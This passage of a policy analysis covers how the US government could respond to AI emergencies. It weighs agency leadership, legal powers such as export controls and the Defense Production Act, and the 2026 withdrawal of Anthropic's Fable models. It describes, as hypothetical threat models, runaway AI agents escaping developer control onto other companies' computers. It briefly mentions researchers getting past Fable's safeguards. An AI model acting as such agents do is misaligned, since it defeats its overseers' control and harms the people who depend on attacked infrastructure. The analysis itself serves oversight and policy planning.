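| Whether to accuse or retaliate against a foreign state | President, advised by the National Security Council | General procedures only |
| Whom the developer calls first | The developer | October guidance; Michael's system was still in development |
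| Who directs the removal of agents from other companies' computers | Unclear | Apparently none |
| Who withdraws a mistaken accusation | White House, probably | Apparently none |

Classified or unpublished plans may fill some of these gaps, but they would be of limited use to a cloud company or utility that had never seen them.

The example is also optimistic about detection. The invented company takes 40 hours to notice its missing agents, whereas Anthropic needed about ten weeks to notice one form. Officials could improve the odds at almost no cost by having CAISSI call each frontier developer before the president accuses anyone of a major cyberattack. CAISSI would ask each developer to search its records for the attacker's commands and servers. In the example, a match would arrive 20 hours sooner. If no developer found a match, runaway agents would still be possible, because a developer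 might miss them and some models run outside any developer's control.

### Who should lead

CNAS wants the government to make the testing centre, now CAISSI, its interagency lead for AI risks. CNAS also wants a permanent working group on AI and national security, which the White House science office and the National Security Council would lead jointly. The group would report regularly to Congress. In the blackout, CAISSI's staff would join the response meetings by hour 20, and they are the officials most likely to ask whether an AI agent could have caused it.

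But leading on AI risks is different from leading the response to a blackout. CAISSI can't direct a utility or arrest anyone, and it has about $15 million a year and no settled leadership. Its place in the government is also uncertain. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that some of its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Other agencies and the public will rely on the centre's technical judgement in a crisis only if they believe that nobody has adjusted it for political reasons.

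The alternative is for the White House or the intelligence community to take charge, and Clayton's leadership of the Super Intelligence Force comes closest to this. A leader close to the president can settle disputes between departments quickly. As director of national intelligence, Clayton could also compare secret reports about foreign hackers with an AI company's warning, which might let him correct the mistake in the blackout faster than anyone else.

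He might also find it harder to admit a mistake, because he would both oversee the agencies that blamed a foreign state and lead the response based on their judgement. Intelligence officials are used to secrecy, while utilities and hospitals need plain instructions that people without clearances can read. White House offices also come and go with presidents. Congress created one for pandemic preparedness in 2022, and by mid-2025 it was largely empty.

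There are good reasons to keep the existing division of duties, even though it looks complicated in the table. FEMA knows how to move generators and the Energy Department knows the grid, whatever caused the blackout. A new AI emergency agency would have to learn these skills or borrow them. The existing arrangement fails mainly in the last 32 hours of the example, when the suspect changes and no agency is clearly responsible for the next decision.

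It is probably best to leave agencies in charge of the consequences they already handle and assign only the jobs that no agency has. CAISI would lead the technical analysis and keep a duty officer available at all hours. The FBI would coordinate the removal of AI agents from other companies' computers, since it already works with cloud providers and foreign police. The National Security Council would settle disputes, and CNAS's working group would be responsible for the playbook after the force's 120 days end. This would require few new staff, but CAISI would need a director who stays in the post, and other agencies would have to accept its judgement.

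CNAS also wants regular exercises with companies and a way to review each incident afterwards. The government once had a body for reviewing major cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. CNAS also wants talks with other countries, including adversaries, about handling AI incidents as they happen, which would matter a great deal if the last copies of the agents were running in the country Washington had just blamed.

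## What legal powers the government has

Officials need to know which law allows a step before they write it into a playbook. FEMA needs authority to spend money on generators, and an AI company ordered to shut down a model will ask which statute requires it to comply. Congress has not passed an emergency law for AI, so officials would have to use laws it passed for wars, hurricanes, epidemics and trade.

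| Power | Trigger | Could it stop an American company's AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | The president declares an emergency or major disaster | No |
| Public health powers | The health secretary declares a public health emergency | No |
| Defense Production Act | The president decides that an order would promote the national defence | Doubtful |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department sees a national security risk in an export | It did in June 2026, on disputed legal grounds |
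| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad | Doubtful |
| Communications Act, wartime provisions | The president proclaims a war or threat of war | Perhaps, by cutting network links |
| CISA directives | CISA identifies a threat to federal systems | Only in civilian federal agencies |

### Disaster relief and public health

The Stafford Act of 1988 authorizes most federal disaster relief. A governor usually asks for help, and once the president declares an emergency or major disaster, FEMA can pay for shelters and supplies and call on other agencies. The president can act without a governor's request when the main responsibility is federal, as Bill Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995.

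The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A cyberattack that set transformers on fire would probably qualify. One that only disabled hospital computers might count as an emergency, for which federal aid is limited to $5 million unless the president decides that people urgently need more.

After a biological attack, the health secretary could declare a public health emergency for 90 days at a time, which frees money and lets the department relax some of its rules. Under other laws, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise unapproved vaccines, and their makers are protected from lawsuits. These powers suit an AI-assisted attack because they don't depend on how someone made the pathogen. But they wouldn't cover the AI model itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on evictions that health officials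 had justified as a way to slow COVID-19, and it would probably be at least as sceptical of a health order to withdraw software.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has since widened its definition of national defence to cover many civil emergencies. The act is most useful for getting goods and services that are in short supply. The government can require companies to fill its orders before other customers', as it did for masks and ventilators during COVID-19. In an AI emergency, it could demand chips, cloud computing or first use of a model that finds software flaws.

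The act also protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by a legal think tank. Rival developers could use such an agreement to share warnings or pause training together.

Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report their safety tests. The free-market Mercatus Center called important parts of his order a significant overreach, but LawAI found the main public arguments against the order's legality weak.

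Stopping a model would require a much bolder reading of the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities", so officials might deny chips to a company that failed to meet safety conditions, or order it to do other work first. LawAI calls such a use of the act unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic lift its ban on the Pentagon using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the government's authority to do this depends on whether Claude without the restrictions is the same product on different terms or a new product, which the act doesn't clearly let the government demand.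 He adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough.

Congress also renews the act for limited periods. As of February 2026, the act was due to expire at the end of that September, so a playbook that relies on it needs an alternative in case Congress lets it lapse.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls limit what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence for technology that matters to national security. It can also impose this requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

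These controls best fit the transfer of model weights, since someone can physically send those abroad. They are of little use against a model whose weights anyone can already download, and the rules generally exempt published software.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block payments and other dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but only to address a threat that comes substantially from outside the United States. It would therefore work much better against a foreign government, or a foreign cloud company that rented computers to hackers, than against an American company's runaway AI agents. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that an AI model and its answers arguably qualify.

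### The Communications Act and CISA's directives

In a war or threat of war, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication. Officials might use this power to cut a data centre's network links, though cutting a shared cable would also disconnect other customers. Congress had telegraph and telephone lines in mind, and it is unclear whether a data centre itself counts as a wire communication facility. The act's radio provisions apply in a wider range of emergencies, but LawAI considers them among the less promising powers for controlling AI.

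CISA's directives are faster but bind only civilian federal agencies. During the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, CISA gave those agencies until noon the next day to disconnect the compromised software. It could order them just as quickly to stop using a dangerous AI model, but it couldn't give that order to a bank, a hospital or the Pentagon.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend against hackers. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including the company's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within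 hours.

The government and Anthropic disagree about why the export controls were necessary. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

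Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor, already known, and within the ability of publicly available models to find. It later reported that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but they address what Fable added to the tools hackers already had, which is the most important question. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable did little for security.

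Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Both models returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied them to every foreigner in the world, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

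The biggest legal uncertainty is whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to such use. The bill would probably be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

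Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that experts can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner that version as an export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

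A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Switching off a model or a data centre

The June episode suggests that the government can get an American developer to switch off a model within hours, even without clear legal authority to require it. Violating export controls can lead to prison, and few executives would risk that while waiting for a judge to rule. A company could instead comply and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

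An export order covers only foreigners, though, which leaves a large gap. The order on Fable removed it from American computers because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from its foreign ones. A developer that checked its users' nationality could comply with the same order and keep serving every American. The order also wouldn't require anyone to delete runaway agents from a server in the United States.

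There is no comparable precedent for a data centre. If AI agents inside one were attacking the power grid, the president could declare a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary might then use a 2015 law to issue emergency orders to utilities for up to 15 days at a time. Using that law to cut off a single customer would be new and legally debatable. A president might also claim the authority directly from the Constitution, as Harry Truman did when he seized the country's steel mills in April 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

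In many loss-of-control emergencies, the developer would want to stop the system as much as the government would, so the government would not need a legal order. The law matters more when the developer disputes the danger, as Anthropic did, or when copies have reached other people's machines. In the second case, the FBI could seek a court warrant like the one it obtained in 2021, which let it delete hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned American servers without first asking the owners. Officials could draft the application in advance and leave blanks for the details, but the warrant would not cover computers abroad.

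### GPT-5.6 and the licensing dispute

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began the limited release on June 26 with about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But it argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending against hackers.

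After more government testing, OpenAI scheduled a general release for July 9. Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He had already argued this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. After what happened to Anthropic, he wrote, no developer could treat a government request as optional. Free-market critics agree. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the Fable letter the preclearance regime that Trump's June 2 executive order had disclaimed, and Foundation for American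 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a preapproval system that is voluntary in name only.

The text of the executive order restricts the government less than this debate suggests. It rules out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the sentence begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the voluntary testing scheme, with its 30 days of early access. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. The Fable letter did not contradict the wording of the order, though a company that had read the order as a promise would reasonably feel misled.

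The critics are largely right that the government was in effect requiring licences in June. According to the letter, Anthropic needed a licence for Fable. No law made OpenAI wait, but it had just seen the penalty for displeasing the government. Both companies faced the burdens of licensing without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would provide. However, both cases came before officials had finished the voluntary framework, so they are weaker evidence of a permanent licensing system.

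### Proposals for new powers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to take part in testing by the Energy Department. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Several other bills deal with parts of the problem.

| Bill | Subject | Furthest stage reported |
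|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory federal testing | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on foreigners' remote use of American technology | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Oversight of frontier models, with a role for outside evaluators | Introduced in 2026 |
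| AI Kill Switch Act | Government restrictions on dangerous models | Introduced in 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

CNAS's proposed backup plan for compulsory testing is more modest. The White House science office would prepare it with the Commerce Department's testing centre, and it would also cover information sharing. The plan would have to define in advance what counts as a failure of the voluntary system, such as a developer refusing access or hiding a serious incident. It would probably also need a draft bill. The Defense Production Act may let officials demand information, but a Just Security article on the June 2 order argues that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

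Some in the industry support giving the government compulsory powers. Anthropic said on the day of the withdrawal that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the statute allowing this was fair, transparent and based on technical facts. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate and "well-defined government response capabilities".

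The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that a government that can delay a product can extract concessions from its maker. Officials might begin by asking for safety tests and later ask the company to make the model say, or not say, certain things. Anthropic's complaint about the Fable letter also applies to badly written laws. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a law requiring the recall of any model with a known jailbreak would stop nearly all releases.

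The institute's argument is weaker if the government would intervene even without a new law, as it did in June using a power whose limits were unsettled. A statute could at least require evidence and allow appeals. But it would also make intervention more acceptable and more routine, so a badly drafted one could be worse than the current uncertainty.

### Ending an emergency

Presidents can start using emergency powers more easily than Congress can end their use. A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which can be done indefinitely. Congress can vote to end it, but needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full, then vetoed two resolutions to end the emergency. Presidents were still renewing Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran more than 45 years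 later. The export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic don't require a declared emergency, so Congress can't remove them by ending one.

Critics of the Fable letter suspect that the administration was also retaliating against Anthropic. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American firm. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this, because it shows that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and outsiders can't tell how much of that difference was due to its alleged refusal to cooperate.

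The Center for American Progress imagines subtler abuses, such as an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying the release of a company's model to help a competitor in which the president had invested.

Leicht expects security controls to accumulate even when officials retreat from the harshest ones. The Fable case partly supports this. The controls lasted only 18 days, but when they ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power. Some of this built on earlier cooperation. Leicht proposes that Congress pass the FRONTIER Act soon, because he thinks even an imperfect law would make officials hesitate before acting alone.

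The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A time limit would strengthen these protections if the government had to justify any extension. For example, if a law let officials take a model offline for 72 hours on written evidence and only a judge could extend the order, Commerce would have had until the evening of Monday, June 15, to persuade a judge that Fable was more dangerous than the models already on sale.
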